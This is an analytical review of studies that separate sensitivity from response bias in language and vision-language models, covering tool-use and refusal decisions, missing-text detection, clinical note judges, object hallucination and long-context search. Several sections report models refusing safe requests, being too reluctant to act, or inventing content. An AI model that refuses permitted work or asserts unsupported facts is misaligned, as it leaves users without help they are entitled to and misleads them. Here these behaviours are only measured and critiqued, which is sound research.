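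Part of this overreaction reflects a general change of scale, because the post-trained models gave more extreme log-odds to the texts as well. The prompt's wording also affected the shift, and Gemma's fell to 5.61, still twice the ideal, when the prompt gave the share of human-written texts first.

For hallucination, the result suggests that a statement such as "half of these names are invented" could affect a base model too little and an assistant too much. None of these studies tested this, and judging who wrote a text differs from judging whether a name is real, because the model's input contains the whole text when it judges authorship.

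Laubrock's results also limit Cacioli's conclusion that post-training mainly moves the criterion. On the authorship task, post-training lowered sensitivity by 0.34 on average. Some models even preferred the answer "AI" more strongly for human-written texts than for AI-written ones, which a shift in criterion cannot explain. Simple classifiers trained on the models' internal activity separated the texts well (median d′ between 1.35 and 3.70, depending on the type of text), so the information was present in the models. On another task, post-training greatly improved the answers of several base models that had judged negated statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China" poorly, although their internal activity distinguished true from false ones almost perfectly.

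### Deciding when to act and when to refuse

Two studies from autumn 2026 separate sensitivity and criterion in decisions that chatbots and agents make routinely. In the study by Dong and colleagues, "yes" means using a tool, such as a humidifier in a dry room. In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (Gupta and Tanwisuth, 2026), "yes" means refusing a request, and the signal is that the request is unsafe. A positive criterion therefore means a bias against using the tool in the first study and against refusing in the second.

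Dong and colleagues used an existing benchmark to show that a single score is not enough to describe how a model makes decisions. Two models, gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini, had almost the same balanced accuracy (0.65 and 0.64) at deciding when to call a tool. Gemma rarely called one, even when it should have, while Phi called one on most examples, including many where it shouldn't have.

On their own test, they plotted how often each of 44 open models said "yes" against a score for how much the tool would help. The steepness of the curve measures sensitivity, and the point where the curve crosses one half gives the criterion. Sensitivity rose with size within most model families. The criterion was less predictable, and two releases of the same 24-billion-parameter Mistral model had criteria on opposite sides of zero. Of the 21 models whose criterion they could estimate well, 18 were too reluctant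 to act. They retested 16 models with reversed questions, and in four of them a preference for the word "No" explained most of the reluctance. The other 12 remained conservative after the analysis removed that preference.

The researchers then changed the criterion directly. They found a direction in a model's internal activity that distinguished its "yes" answers from its "no" answers, and pushed the activity along it. They also trained four models to imitate copies of themselves altered in this way. For Qwen3-8B, the crossing point moved from +2.33 to −2.11, which means the model went from too reluctant to say "yes" to too ready, while the steepness went from 0.47 to 0.55. None of the four models showed a significant change in sensitivity, though the data for two of them were also consistent with a modest change.

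Gupta and Tanwisuth changed only the system prompt, the developer's instructions that precede the user's message. They tested 13 models with eight kinds of prompt, each in three versions: vague, explicit, and explicit with a rule for doubtful cases. The average c was 0.30 with prompts that stressed refusing and 0.55 with prompts that stressed answering, and every model's c was lower with the refusal prompts. For a model with a d′ of 2.4, about the average, switching from the answering prompts to the refusal prompts would raise the share of unsafe requests refused from 74% to 82%, and the share of safe requests refused from 4% to 7%.

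More explicit instructions similarly lowered c from 0.51 to 0.36 but hardly changed d′ (2.36 for the vague prompts and 2.41 for the most explicit). The kind of prompt did affect d′ slightly, which was 2.46 with answering prompts and 2.25 with prompts that told the model to rely on evidence.

The measurements have some weaknesses. A small language model classified the replies without seeing the requests, and the analysis counted a clarifying question as a failure to refuse. The three most advanced models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, answered only 28 to 30 requests in each condition, so the evidence comes mostly from open models.

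The average model was reluctant to refuse in one study, while most models were reluctant to act in the other. These results give little support to premise 4 if it means that models say "yes" by default whatever the question. Dong and colleagues also found that a model's criterion on their test did not consistently predict its criterion on other tests of when to act. For the benchmark on which Gemma and Phi differed so much, the correlation was −0.01. A model's readiness to act on their test is therefore a poor predictor of its readiness to call a tool, and probably a worse predictor of whether it will write a biography of Edvin Tarrow.

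## Tests of whether models notice missing text

Servajean and Servajean tested a small case of noticing an absence by asking models whether a "the" had been deleted from a sentence. If absence supplies no evidence of its own, as Premise 1 of the hypothesis states, models should do badly at such tasks. Other researchers have tested models on missing lines, missing list entries and missing facts in medical notes.

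### AbsenceBench

In *AbsenceBench*, Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) gave models an original document and a copy with about 10% of its elements removed, and asked them to list what was missing. In the poetry task, the prompt presents the copy as a student's recitation and asks which lines the student missed. The other tasks use number sequences and GitHub pull requests, which are proposed changes to software, written as lists of added and deleted lines. The benchmark has 4,302 problems, and a typical prompt is about 5,000 tokens long.

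The score is F1, which combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of listed lines that are really missing. Recall, the hit rate, is the share of missing lines that the model lists.

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a copy of a 100-line poem is missing 10 lines, and a model lists 12 lines as missing, 8 of them correctly. Its precision is 67%, its recall is 80% and its F1 is 73%. A model that listed every line of the poem would have 100% recall but only 10% precision, and its F1 would be 18%.

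The table gives F1 scores, in percent, for some of the 14 models. "Thinking" means that the model wrote out its reasoning before answering.

| Model | Average | Numbers | Poems | Pull requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking | 71.2 | 95.4 | 87.3 | 30.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking | 69.6 | 96.0 | 72.7 | 40.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 66.9 | 91.4 | 73.5 | 35.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 49.3 | 57.5 | 54.3 | 36.2 |
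| GPT-4o | 42.0 | 48.1 | 38.4 | 39.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 40.2 | 58.7 | 32.8 | 29.0 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 35.5 | 45.0 | 30.2 | 31.3 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 14.7 | 21.9 | 4.9 | 17.3 |

These models date from early 2025 or before. The website for the benchmark introduced in *AbsenceBench: Language Models Can't Tell What's Missing* still ranked the same models highest in June 2026, and nobody seems to have published scores for the leading models of 2026. Current models may do much better.

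An F1 of 70% also doesn't imply poor sensitivity, because F1 doesn't include correct rejections. The model in the example listed 80% of the missing lines and only 4% of the 90 lines still present, which gives a d′ of about 2.5.

When Fu and colleagues varied the share of deleted lines between zero and a half, models did surprisingly worse on documents with fewer deletions, especially poems and number sequences. They suggest that when many lines are deleted, the deleted lines tend to be next to each other, so a model can copy out a whole missing passage without interruption. But F1 would rise with the number of deletions even if the model's behaviour stayed the same. With the hit and false-alarm rates from the example, F1 is 40% when 2% of the lines are missing, 73% when 10% are, and 87% when half are, so part of the finding may come from how F1 is calculated.

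If a precise expectation makes a gap easier to notice, models should do better on number sequences than on poems. They did in 14 of the 16 sets of scores, which include two models twice because each ran both with and without thinking. But the number sequences were also much shorter on average, and some were in random order, where no number is predictable from its neighbours. Comparing ordered with random sequences would be a better test.

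### Why a gap has no key

Fu and colleagues suspect that models overlook gaps because of attention, the mechanism that moves information between positions in a transformer. At each position in the text, the model computes three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. To update position t, it multiplies the query there with the key of every position i up to t, and converts the results into weights that add up to 1:

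a(t,i) = exp(q_t · k_i) / Σ_j exp(q_t · k_j)

The model then adds up the values of those positions, each multiplied by its weight. Positions whose keys match the query well contribute most to the result.

If someone deletes 121 from the sequence 117, 121, 125, 129, then 117 and 125 become adjacent, and each still has a key. The gap between them isn't a position in the text, so it has no key for a query to match and no value to contribute. Because the attention weights always add up to 1, attention returns a mixture of the values that are present, never an empty result.

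To test this explanation, Fu and colleagues marked each gap with either the words "missing line" in brackets or a row of ten underscores. Across three models and both markers, scores rose by a relative average of 35.7%, or about 16 percentage points. With the "missing line" marker, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's average rose from 66.9% to 83.3%, and Llama 4 Maverick's rose from 40.2% to 62.1%.

Besides supplying a key, the markers show the model how many gaps there are and where, so it only has to find the corresponding lines in the original. Even with this help, GPT-4.1 mini scored 50.4% on poems and Claude 64.9% on pull requests. If missing keys were the only problem, the scores should have been close to 100%.

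### Attention features that depend on absence

Attention can also produce a signal that depends on something being absent. Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Rule-Based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, studied GPT-2 small, an early language model. They split the output of its attention layers into features (patterns of activity that tend to occur in particular contexts) and looked for rules that predict when each feature is active.

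One feature is active at the end of web addresses, where "com" follows "://". If "twitter" appears in the text, it draws attention away from "://" and suppresses the feature. An active feature therefore indicates that the text contains a web address but not "twitter". Friedman and colleagues call this an absence rule.

This follows from the attention formula. Suppose that, before the weights are scaled to add up to 1, "://" has a weight of 4 and the rest of the text has a weight of 1. If "://" contributes +1 to the feature and the rest contributes nothing, the feature's activity is 4/5, or 0.8. Adding "twitter", with a weight of 15 and a contribution of −0.2, raises the total weight to 20 and lowers the activity to 4/20 − 0.2 × 15/20, or 0.05. Because "twitter" suppresses the feature, the feature is active only when the word is absent, even though nothing in the text marks its absence.

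Such rules seem to be common even in the model's first layer, although the paper's estimates range from over a quarter of the features to a majority. To check that the extra words caused the suppression, Friedman and colleagues added one to four copies of them to real text. The features' activity fell further with each copy.

Absence rules show that attention can signal some absences, which counts against the broad claim that it cannot represent absence. They resemble the minimal self-model that Mazor and Fleming allowed for in visual search, in which the system only needs to respond differently if the target is there. But each rule concerns a particular word that the model learned about in training. In AbsenceBench, any line could be missing and the model has to work out which one from the prompt, so the rules do not show that attention can signal the absence of an arbitrary line of a poem.

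### Comparing two texts

Fu and colleagues also ran a control in which they added lines to the copy instead of deleting any. Three models had F1 scores of nearly 99.5% for identifying the added lines in poems, and between 86.2% and 97.1% in pull requests. On average, these scores were 56.9 percentage points higher than the same models' scores for deletions.

The comparison exaggerates the difference between insertions and deletions, because the inserted lines were about Harry Potter and the prompt included this detail. A model could pick them out of a nineteenth-century poem or a piece of code without looking at the original. Inserting other lines by the same poet would have been a fairer control.

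There is also a logical problem with contrasting missing and inserted lines. A line missing from the copy is an extra line in the original. In both tasks, the model has to look for each line of one text in the other, so finding an inserted line also means noticing that its match is absent from the original.

The order of the texts may matter more. When a language model processes a prompt, each position can draw only on itself and earlier positions. The model can therefore compare a line inserted into the copy with the original, which came first, but it processes each line of the original before the copy is available for comparison. Showing the copy first would test whether this explains the difficulty.

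Several other results suggest that AbsenceBench partly measures how carefully a model can align two long texts. Scores on poems fell as the texts grew longer. Thinking raised scores by 7.9% but used about 8,000 extra tokens, and Fu and colleagues suspect that the models were using them to reconstruct the document. Claude's score on poems fell from 78.8% to 66.1% when the explanation of which text was which came after the two texts instead of before them.

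Fu and colleagues point out that a short program could solve the task by comparing the lines. A model that can write and run code could use such a program, and there is some evidence that this works. Wizwand's leaderboard page *Omission Detection on AbsenceBench (val)* lists results from May 2026 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older model, in a setup whose label refers to code. The model scored 98.6% on poems and 100% on numbers, far above its successor's results without code, but the page gives few details of the method.

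The same setup scored only 44.7% on pull requests, although a line-by-line comparison should do nearly as well there. GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet also scored almost the same on pull requests, despite large gaps between them on the other two tasks. The low scores may therefore partly reflect how models format code or how the benchmark matches their answers.

If a model identified the missing text using code, that would show that the prompt contains enough evidence of what is missing and that the model understands the question, but not that it can make the comparison without a tool.

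### Missing facts in clinical notes

Comparing lines doesn't help when the missing information has no fixed wording. For example, a doctor's note may leave out a drug allergy that the patient mentioned in conversation. Fox, Markham and colleagues studied this problem in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), using notes of the kind that AI systems draft from recorded consultations. Developers often check such notes with an AI judge, a second model that reads the transcript and the note and reports problems.

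To measure how well judges do this, the researchers needed notes with one known error each. All 98 of the clinicians' notes that they checked differed from the transcript in some material way, so they listed the facts in each transcript, repaired the notes to match, and made flawed copies of the repaired notes. The main test used 293 copies with a fact removed and 202 with something added or altered.

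The researchers tried eight versions of the judge. Some checked only whether the transcript supported the note, while others also looked for omissions. Some answered yes or no, and others gave a score from 0 to 10. They asked each judge either once or eight times.

The judges rated the flawed note below its repaired version in 79% to 94% of pairs when the flaw was added or altered content, but in only 50% to 63% when it was an omission. Ties counted as half, so chance is 50%. Two of the designs showed a similar gap with a judge from the Gemini family.

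In everyday use, a judge sees a single note, without a matching version to compare it with. The table shows how often each of four methods flagged notes with an omission and how often it flagged complete notes. The values of d′ and c follow from these two rates, assuming equal variances.

| Method | Notes with an omission flagged | Complete notes flagged | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no judge, checks support only | 9.6% | 7.4% | 0.14 | 1.38 |
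| Yes/no judge, checks for omissions too | 42.3% | 32.1% | 0.27 | 0.33 |
| Separate check of each fact | 24.6% | 2.7% | 1.24 | 1.31 |
| One prompt that lists facts, then checks them | 36.9% | 6.2% | 1.20 | 0.93 |

Telling the judge to look for omissions made it much more likely to flag any note but hardly improved its sensitivity. Most other changes to wording, format or repetition also had little effect on sensitivity. One exception was an explicit instruction to report omissions, which raised detection from 13.1% to 25.6% while false alarms stayed at 12.1%.

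### Why a list of facts helped

The two successful methods first list the facts in the transcript and then look for each one in the note. In the version with separate checks, one step extracts the facts without seeing the note, another grades their importance, and a third decides whether each fact is present. The system flags the note if a critical fact is absent. The other version does both the listing and the checking in a single prompt and lets the model reason before it answers.

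Fox and colleagues measured how much each part helped on 131 held-out notes with omissions. A judge that gave the whole note one score ranked 57.0% of the pairs correctly. Giving it the list of facts raised this to 63.4%, and having it give a separate verdict on each fact raised it to 78.6%. The list therefore accounted for about 30% of the gain. With extra reasoning, the original judge reached 67.0% without the list and 69.9% with it, so extra reasoning does not fully explain the gain from separate verdicts.

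One missing fact can easily go unnoticed in a single score. When the system averaged its verdicts on about 38 facts per note, complete notes scored 0.953 and notes with omissions scored 0.929. At a false-alarm rate of 2.1%, a threshold on this average caught 7.6% of the omissions. Flagging a note whenever the system judged any critical fact missing caught 20.6%, using the same verdicts and false-alarm rate.

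A list also replaces the vague question of whether anything is missing with specific ones, such as whether the note mentions an allergy to clindamycin, an antibiotic. The judge may still have to conclude that a fact is absent, but it can search for that particular fact, like Mazor's shopper who knows which shelf durians go on.

The method can even reverse the asymmetry. The system with separate checks ranked 79.5% of omission pairs correctly when the researchers averaged its verdicts, but only 66.1% of pairs with added or altered content. It draws its list of checks from the transcript, so the list doesn't include symptoms invented in the note. An ordinary judge probably starts from the note, which lacks the omitted facts. The errors a judge catches seem to depend heavily on which text it uses to decide what to check.

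This weakens the study's support for premise 1. To recognize an invented symptom, a judge may have to notice that nothing in the transcript supports it. That is also a judgement of absence, and the ordinary judges did well on such errors. They may sometimes have relied on implausible wording instead, since one of them could often pick out clinically wrong statements in other medical texts without any transcript. The reversal also did not appear with the single-prompt method, which still did much better on additions and alterations (97.8%) than on omissions (67.0%).

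People may not share the judges' difficulty with omissions. In a study by Biro and colleagues that Fox and colleagues cite, physicians reviewing AI-drafted patient messages caught between a quarter and a third of the omissions, and between a quarter and a third of the factual errors. The task was different, so the comparison is rough, but it provides no evidence that models inherited this difficulty from humans.

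The detection rates also depend on the use of artificial notes. On 261 notes from commercial products, the separate checks flagged 51.7% of those with a confirmed omission and 22.4% of those without a confirmed error. The single prompt flagged 85.1% and 44.2% of the same groups, respectively. Some of the apparent false alarms may be real omissions that the earlier review missed. Both methods also missed nearly all deletions when the note repeated the deleted fact elsewhere. The separate checks flagged none of those 57 notes and the single prompt flagged four, though a reader of the whole note could still find the information.

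### Overlooking an omission and asserting a falsehood

Fu and colleagues suggest that hallucinations and oversights may both come from models' difficulty recognizing when information is absent. Their experiments cannot test this, because they test whether models notice deleted text. Overlooking a deletion is a miss, while inventing a person's biography is a false alarm. A model could make either error without the other. For example, it could find every line deleted from a poem and still invent a biography of Edvin Tarrow.

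The tests also give the model a reference text, which a question about Tarrow does not. AbsenceBench and the clinical notes study therefore provide evidence about premise 1 but little about the self-model in premise 2. Neither study compared confidence after "absent" and "present" answers, so they don't test the prediction that confidence is less reliable after "absent" answers.

A model can make both errors at once when it has to name what is missing without a reference text. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) describes a test in which Qwen2.5 models reviewed answer lists built from WordNet, a database of English word meanings. Each of the 240 lists came in three versions: correct, with two wrong entries added, and with two correct entries removed. The models could add or remove entries.

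| Model | Wrong entries caught | Missing entries restored | Unsupported entries added to each correct list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 70.6% | 10.0% | 1.10 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 86.0% | 14.8% | 1.18 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 86.0% | 37.5% | 5.46 |

To catch a wrong entry, a model only has to judge a word already in the list, but to restore a missing entry, it has to generate the word itself. The largest model restored the most missing entries, but it also reported omissions so readily that it added an average of more than five unsupported entries to each list that had nothing missing.

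## Tests of whether models report things that are not there

Hallucinations are false alarms, like the unsupported words that the Qwen2.5 models added to complete lists. Photographs make these errors easy to count because an experimenter can check whether a photograph contains a dog, for example, and so tell which questions are signal trials and which are noise trials.

### "Is there a dog in the image?"

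Li, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, first tested several vision-language models, which accept pictures as well as text, by asking for captions and counting the objects mentioned that weren't in the picture. The results depended heavily on the prompt. When they asked LLaVA, an early open model, for "a short caption", 33% of its captions mentioned such an object, compared with 63% when they asked for "a brief description". The descriptions were about 40% longer, which gave the model more chances to go wrong. The count also excludes real objects that the model left out, so it can't be used to separate sensitivity from the criterion.

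They then devised POPE, short for Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation, which asks about one object at a time: "Is there a dog in the image?" The photographs come from MSCOCO, a large collection with labels for 80 kinds of object. Half the questions are about objects in the photograph. There are three ways of choosing the absent objects for the other half:

- Random: any object that the photograph lacks.
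- Popular: the objects most common in the whole collection that this photograph lacks.
- Adversarial: absent objects that most often appear alongside the ones in the photograph, such as a refrigerator for a kitchen scene without one.

POPE can separate sensitivity from the criterion, although papers usually report only accuracy, F1 and the share of "yes" answers. Because half the objects are present, the hit and false-alarm rates follow from the accuracy a and the share of "yes" answers y:

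H = a + y − ½

FA = y − a + ½

When the absent objects were chosen at random, LLaVA answered "yes" 95% of the time and was right 54% of the time. That means a hit rate of 99.8% and a false-alarm rate of 91%, so d′ is about 1.5 and c about −2.1. With a neutral criterion, the same sensitivity would give 78% accuracy. The estimate is rough because it rests on a handful of misses, but it shows that a model can score close to chance even when it is fairly sensitive to whether an object is present. *How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?* (2026) reports d′ and c for this reason when it asks models whether two photographs show the same individual animal.

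### Why expected objects raise false alarms

In *System-Mediated Attention Imbalances Make Vision-Language Models Say Yes*, Chan, Suresh and colleagues (2026) ran POPE on LLaVA-1.5-7B, a later version of LLaVA that researchers often use to study how such models work. The rates below are calculated from their figures for accuracy and "yes" answers.

| Choice of absent objects | Hits | False alarms | d′ | c |
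|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 90% | 9% | 2.61 | +0.02 |
| Popular | 90% | 14% | 2.36 | −0.11 |
| Adversarial | 90% | 26% | 1.94 | −0.32 |

The model looks more biased toward "yes" on the adversarial questions, but its threshold for saying "yes" may not have changed. The hit rate is the same in all three sets, as it would be with a fixed threshold. The absent objects did change, and those in the adversarial set yield more evidence for "yes". Since c is measured from the midpoint between the two distributions, it falls by half as much as d′ when the noise distribution moves up and the threshold stays fixed. Here d′ fell by 0.67 and c by 0.34.

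An absent refrigerator gets this extra evidence from the rest of the kitchen. Hasanebrahimi, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *VisER*, describe two sources of support for an object that a model mentions in a caption. With o for the object, I for the image and x for the prompt and the caption so far,

log p(o | I, x) = log p(o | x) + log [p(I | o, x) / p(I | x)]

The first term on the right measures how well the word fits the text, and the second measures how well the picture fits the word. Suppose the text alone gives "toothbrush" a probability of 10%, and a bathroom like the one in the picture is four times as likely when a toothbrush is mentioned as it is overall. The picture then raises the probability to 40%, even though it shows no toothbrush.

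A model's own probabilities are therefore a poor guide to whether an object is really there. In captions by four models, the probability of the object's name was higher for a real object than for a hallucinated one only 63% of the time on average. VisER also checks whether the support for the name comes from the part of the picture where the object would be visible and not from the preceding text. It reached 85% on the same measure, which does not depend on a criterion.

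Models also tend to hallucinate common objects. In the captions Li and colleagues studied, roughly half of the hallucinated objects in a picture were among the ten most common in MSCOCO. Much of the models' training on picture questions used MSCOCO images, so they had often seen these objects and the combinations in which they occur. Guessing a common object is reasonable when the view is unclear, but POPE penalizes it because the popular and adversarial sets use cases where the guess is wrong.

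These false-alarm rates also depend on the labels. If the person who labelled a photograph overlooked a cup, POPE treats the cup as absent and scores a correct "yes" as a false alarm.

### Corrections that mostly move the criterion

Li, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *CAST*, noticed that models attend more to a picture when asked to describe it in detail than when asked a specific question about it. They measured how the output of a model's attention heads (the parallel units that make up each attention layer) differs between the two kinds of request, then added the average difference to 100 heads while the model answered other questions. An appendix gives the full counts for LLaVA-1.5-7B on the popular questions, of which 1,500 ask about an object that is present and 1,500 about one that is absent.

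| | Hits | False alarms | Accuracy | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 1,360 | 274 | 86.2% | 2.23 | −0.21 |
| After | 1,277 | 120 | 88.6% | 2.45 | +0.18 |

False alarms fell by more than half, which the paper presents as evidence that the method greatly reduces the bias toward "yes". The shift in the criterion accounts for roughly four fifths of that drop. If c had moved to +0.18 and d′ had stayed at 2.23, the model would have had about 147 false alarms and about 1,236 hits. The modest gain in sensitivity removed another 27 false alarms and recovered some 40 of the hits lost to the stricter criterion.

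Vision-language models direct much of their attention to the start of the prompt, before the picture, where there is often little useful information. Chan and colleagues redistributed this attention between the picture and the question in the last eight of LLaVA-1.5-7B's 32 layers. Accuracy rose on the adversarial questions and fell on the others.

| Absent objects | Accuracy, before → after | d′, before → after | c, before → after |
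|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 90.4% → 88.7% | 2.61 → 2.70 | +0.02 → +0.48 |
| Popular | 88.0% → 87.8% | 2.36 → 2.50 | −0.11 → +0.38 |
| Adversarial | 82.2% → 85.1% | 1.94 → 2.12 | −0.32 → +0.20 |

Chan and colleagues conclude that attention to the start of the prompt makes the model rely on a coarse impression of the scene, which is enough to reject a random absent object but not a refrigerator missing from a kitchen. They also found that the change made the model's internal representations of picture and text less alike, as this account predicts. But the accuracy figures could be explained more simply by the criterion, which rose by about 0.5 in all three sets. This rise improved accuracy where c had been well below zero and reduced it where c had been close to zero, even though sensitivity rose slightly in every set.

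They found a similar pattern on SugarCrepe, which pairs each picture with a correct caption and a slightly altered, incorrect one. Accuracy rose from 57.5% to 62.8%, but d′ fell from about 1.6 to 1.5 and c rose from −1.8 to −1.4.

### One model, five baselines

How well CAST performs depends on the baseline. In the paper's main comparison, LLaVA-1.5-7B without CAST has 81.9% accuracy and an F1 of 80.1% on the popular questions, which implies 73% hits and 9% false alarms. CAST raises hits to 85% and leaves false alarms at about 9%. By these figures, it raises sensitivity from 1.95 to 2.41 and shifts the model's bias slightly toward "yes". The main comparison sampled each answer according to its probability, which may explain part of the discrepancy.

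Jayakumar and Thilak (2026) showed in *Token-Set Choice Confounds POPE* that results also depend on how researchers extract the model's answer. While testing an idea of their own, they found that their baseline for LLaVA-1.5-7B was higher than the published ones. Researchers often score a yes-or-no question by comparing the probabilities of the tokens for "yes" and "no". The model's vocabulary has four tokens for each word: capitalized or lower-case, each with or without a space before it. In 9,000 answers, the model always used the capitalized token with a space, so a script that compares the lower-case tokens without a space is comparing two answers the model never gave.

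On the adversarial questions, this script scored 924 of the model's 1,644 "no" answers as "yes", which raised the measured share of "yes" answers from 45% to 76%. The table shows the uncorrected results for LLaVA-1.5-7B on the popular questions.

| Baseline | Hits | False alarms | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *CAST*, appendix | 91% | 18% | 2.23 | −0.21 |
| *CAST*, main comparison | 73% | 9% | 1.95 | +0.37 |
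| Chan and colleagues | 90% | 14% | 2.36 | −0.11 |
| Jayakumar and Thilak, all eight tokens | 79% | 7% | 2.26 | +0.31 |
| Jayakumar and Thilak, two tokens | 96% | 45% | 1.88 | −0.82 |

The sensitivity estimates are fairly close, but some criterion estimates are positive and others are negative. This model's apparent bias toward "yes" could therefore be due to the set-up as much as to the model.

Jayakumar and Thilak surveyed six papers that report improvements on POPE. None stated how the answers were read, and five reported gains on the adversarial questions that were smaller than the 6.1 points of F1 that the choice of tokens can produce. This doesn't show that any of the six made the mistake. The audit also ran the model in a compressed form, so its scores are not directly comparable with those in the six papers.

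### Where a bias toward "yes" could come from

Researchers often attribute vision-language models' bias toward "yes" to training on questions whose right answer is mostly "yes". *CAST* repeats this explanation, and Chan and colleagues call it tentative. Signal detection theory shows how such training could produce the bias. If misses and false alarms are equally bad, a criterion c is ideal when the odds that an object is present are e^(−c·d′). The criterion of the CAST appendix baseline would be ideal if 61% of the objects asked about were present, and that of the original LLaVA if 96% were. A model trained on such questions would have a criterion that suits its training data but not POPE.

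A single learned base rate can't be the whole explanation, however. LLaVA-1.5-7B said "yes" to 95% of the questions in Winoground, where the wrong captions contain the same words as the right ones in a different order. It said "yes" to only 42% in MME, which covers subjects such as landmarks and artworks. In both tests, "yes" was the right answer to half the questions. Winoground's wrong captions name things that are in the picture, so they probably give the model more misleading evidence, as the adversarial objects do in POPE.

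Some newer models instead miss present objects somewhat more often than they report absent ones. The accuracy and F1 scores that *CAST* reports for Qwen2-VL-7B, InternVL2-8B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B before any correction imply criteria of about +0.3, +0.3 and +0.1. Models that learned to predict text therefore do not always over-report objects.

Chan and colleagues also found that their change to attention affected yes-or-no answers much more than other kinds of output, so they treat the bias toward "yes" as a distinct form of hallucination. A model's criterion on POPE may be a poor predictor of how readily it invents objects in a caption, and a worse predictor of how readily it invents facts in a biography.

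### Invented people, species and works

The closest test of the Edvin Tarrow case is to ask a model for details about things that don't exist, such as the diet of an invented bird or the plot of an invented novel. The test also needs equally obscure real birds and novels to separate sensitivity from the criterion, and someone has to check that no invented name happens to belong to a real thing.

Even then, the result depends on how the experimenter scores wrong answers about real things. Suppose a model answers 90 of 100 questions about real people, 60 of them correctly, and 40 of 100 questions about invented people. If any answer about a real person counts as a hit, d′ is 1.53 and the test measures how well the model tells real people from invented ones. If only a correct answer counts, d′ drops to 0.51. The 30 wrong answers about real people are also hallucinations, but they don't show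 that the model failed to recognize anyone.

The wording of the question is another problem. "What does this bird eat?" implies that the bird exists, since users rarely ask about birds they have invented. A model that treats the question as evidence that the bird exists will answer more readily than if it were asked whether the bird exists.

### Questions about a missing image

A related test asks about an image that has been removed. According to PC Gamer's *OpenAI's performance charts in the GPT-5 launch video are such a mess*, an OpenAI launch slide comparing GPT-5 with the earlier model o3 on "deception" included a measure called "CharXiv missing image". CharXiv is a set of questions about charts from scientific papers. When the chart is missing, the honest reply is to say so.

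Unlike a question about Tarrow, this test requires no self-model, because the prompt either contains an image or doesn't. The difference should be easy to detect, although a deleted image, like a deleted line in AbsenceBench, leaves nothing for the model to attend to. To separate sensitivity from the criterion, an experimenter would also have to count how often the model says an image is missing when it is present.

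Benchmarks can also reward models for answering as though they had seen an image that is missing. The Decoder reports on a study in which models kept up to 99% of their usual accuracy on medical benchmarks after researchers removed the images. The researchers also trained a text-only model with 3 billion parameters on questions about chest X-rays, without the X-rays, and it outscored the leading vision models and radiologists. A model that pointed out that the X-ray was missing would get no credit on such a benchmark. Kalai and colleagues criticized tests that give no credit for "I don't know" on the same grounds.

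### Multiple choice without the right answer

Removing the right option from a multiple-choice question leaves a model with nothing correct to choose. *Knowing Without Naming* (Xia, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used this as a control in a study of words that models cannot name. The study gave models 2,406 definitions in English and Chinese and asked for the word that matched each one. When a model failed in all 21 attempts, it could still usually pick the word from four options. But it might have worked out which option fitted the definition without having known the word.

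To measure this, they replaced the right word with a decoy, a real word that fitted the definition fairly well but wasn't an acceptable answer. They counted a model as settling on the decoy if it chose it in at least three of four orderings of the options. Four models did so in 28% to 41% of cases. Models tend to stick with one word whatever the order, so the rate expected by chance is also high, about 24%. When the right word was among the options, the models chose it 48 to 61 percentage points more often than they had chosen the decoy.

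The researchers also replaced the correct word with an invented one. The models chose it in 7% to 39% of cases in English and 21% to 43% in Chinese, perhaps because they could rule out the three real words.

None of this measures a criterion, because the models had to assert that one of the options was right. Adding "none of these" to both versions of the test would let them decline, and the questions that still contain the right word would serve as signal trials.

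Another part of the study did let models decline. They could reply with the word, a code meaning it was on the tip of their tongue, or a code meaning they didn't know it. Across 14 models and 1,503 English definitions, tip-of-the-tongue replies ranged from 4 for Gemma-3-27B to 1,468 for Mistral-7B, while the number of words a model couldn't name but could recognize ranged only from 132 to 521. Xia and colleagues found that models from the same family reported in similar ways, and that a tip-of-the-tongue reply did not help predict whether a model would recognize the word. How readily a model reports a gap seems to depend much more on its criterion for such reports than on the gap itself.

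One of their examples shows that a wrong answer doesn't prove the information was absent. Given a definition of "unilateralism", Qwen2.5-72B answered "isolationism" all 21 times. It gave the same answer when allowed to say that it couldn't retrieve the word. Yet it picked "unilateralism" from four options in every ordering, and when the researchers gave it the first letter, "u", it produced the word in all 20 attempts.

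When models had failed to name an English word, they succeeded 62% of the time after being given its correct first letter, compared with 11% when they simply tried again. They may have searched for words that fitted both the letter and the original clue instead of recalling a word they already had in mind. Either way, an experimenter who classifies every failed question as a noise trial, assuming the model has no stored answer, will misclassify many of them.

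### A long search that may find nothing

*One ruler to measure them all* (Kim, Russell and colleagues, 2025) tests models on questions that a supplied document may not answer. Its benchmark, ONERULER, hides a sentence in a book, such as one giving the "special magic number" for a certain word, and asks the model for the number. The texts are 8,000 to 128,000 tokens long and cover 26 languages. In earlier versions of this test, the text always contained the answer, and many models scored almost perfectly. Kim and colleagues added a sentence to the instructions telling the model to answer "none" if no such number exists.

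Adding that sentence to the prompt lowered average accuracy on the longest texts by 32%, in a version of the task where the number was always there. Many of the errors were answers of "none". o3-mini-high, an OpenAI reasoning model from early 2025, made this error most often. Its accuracy on the longest English texts was 67% across all the search tasks, including those with several numbers to find or none.

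In signal detection terms these are misses, because the models reported an absence when the text contained a specific answer. They count against premise 4, the idea that models answer by default when the evidence is unclear. Difficulty finding the number can't fully explain the misses, since the same models did much better when the prompt didn't mention "none". Kim and colleagues suspect that the extra sentence made the models too cautious. Explicitly inviting a model to report an absence can apparently move its criterion a long way.

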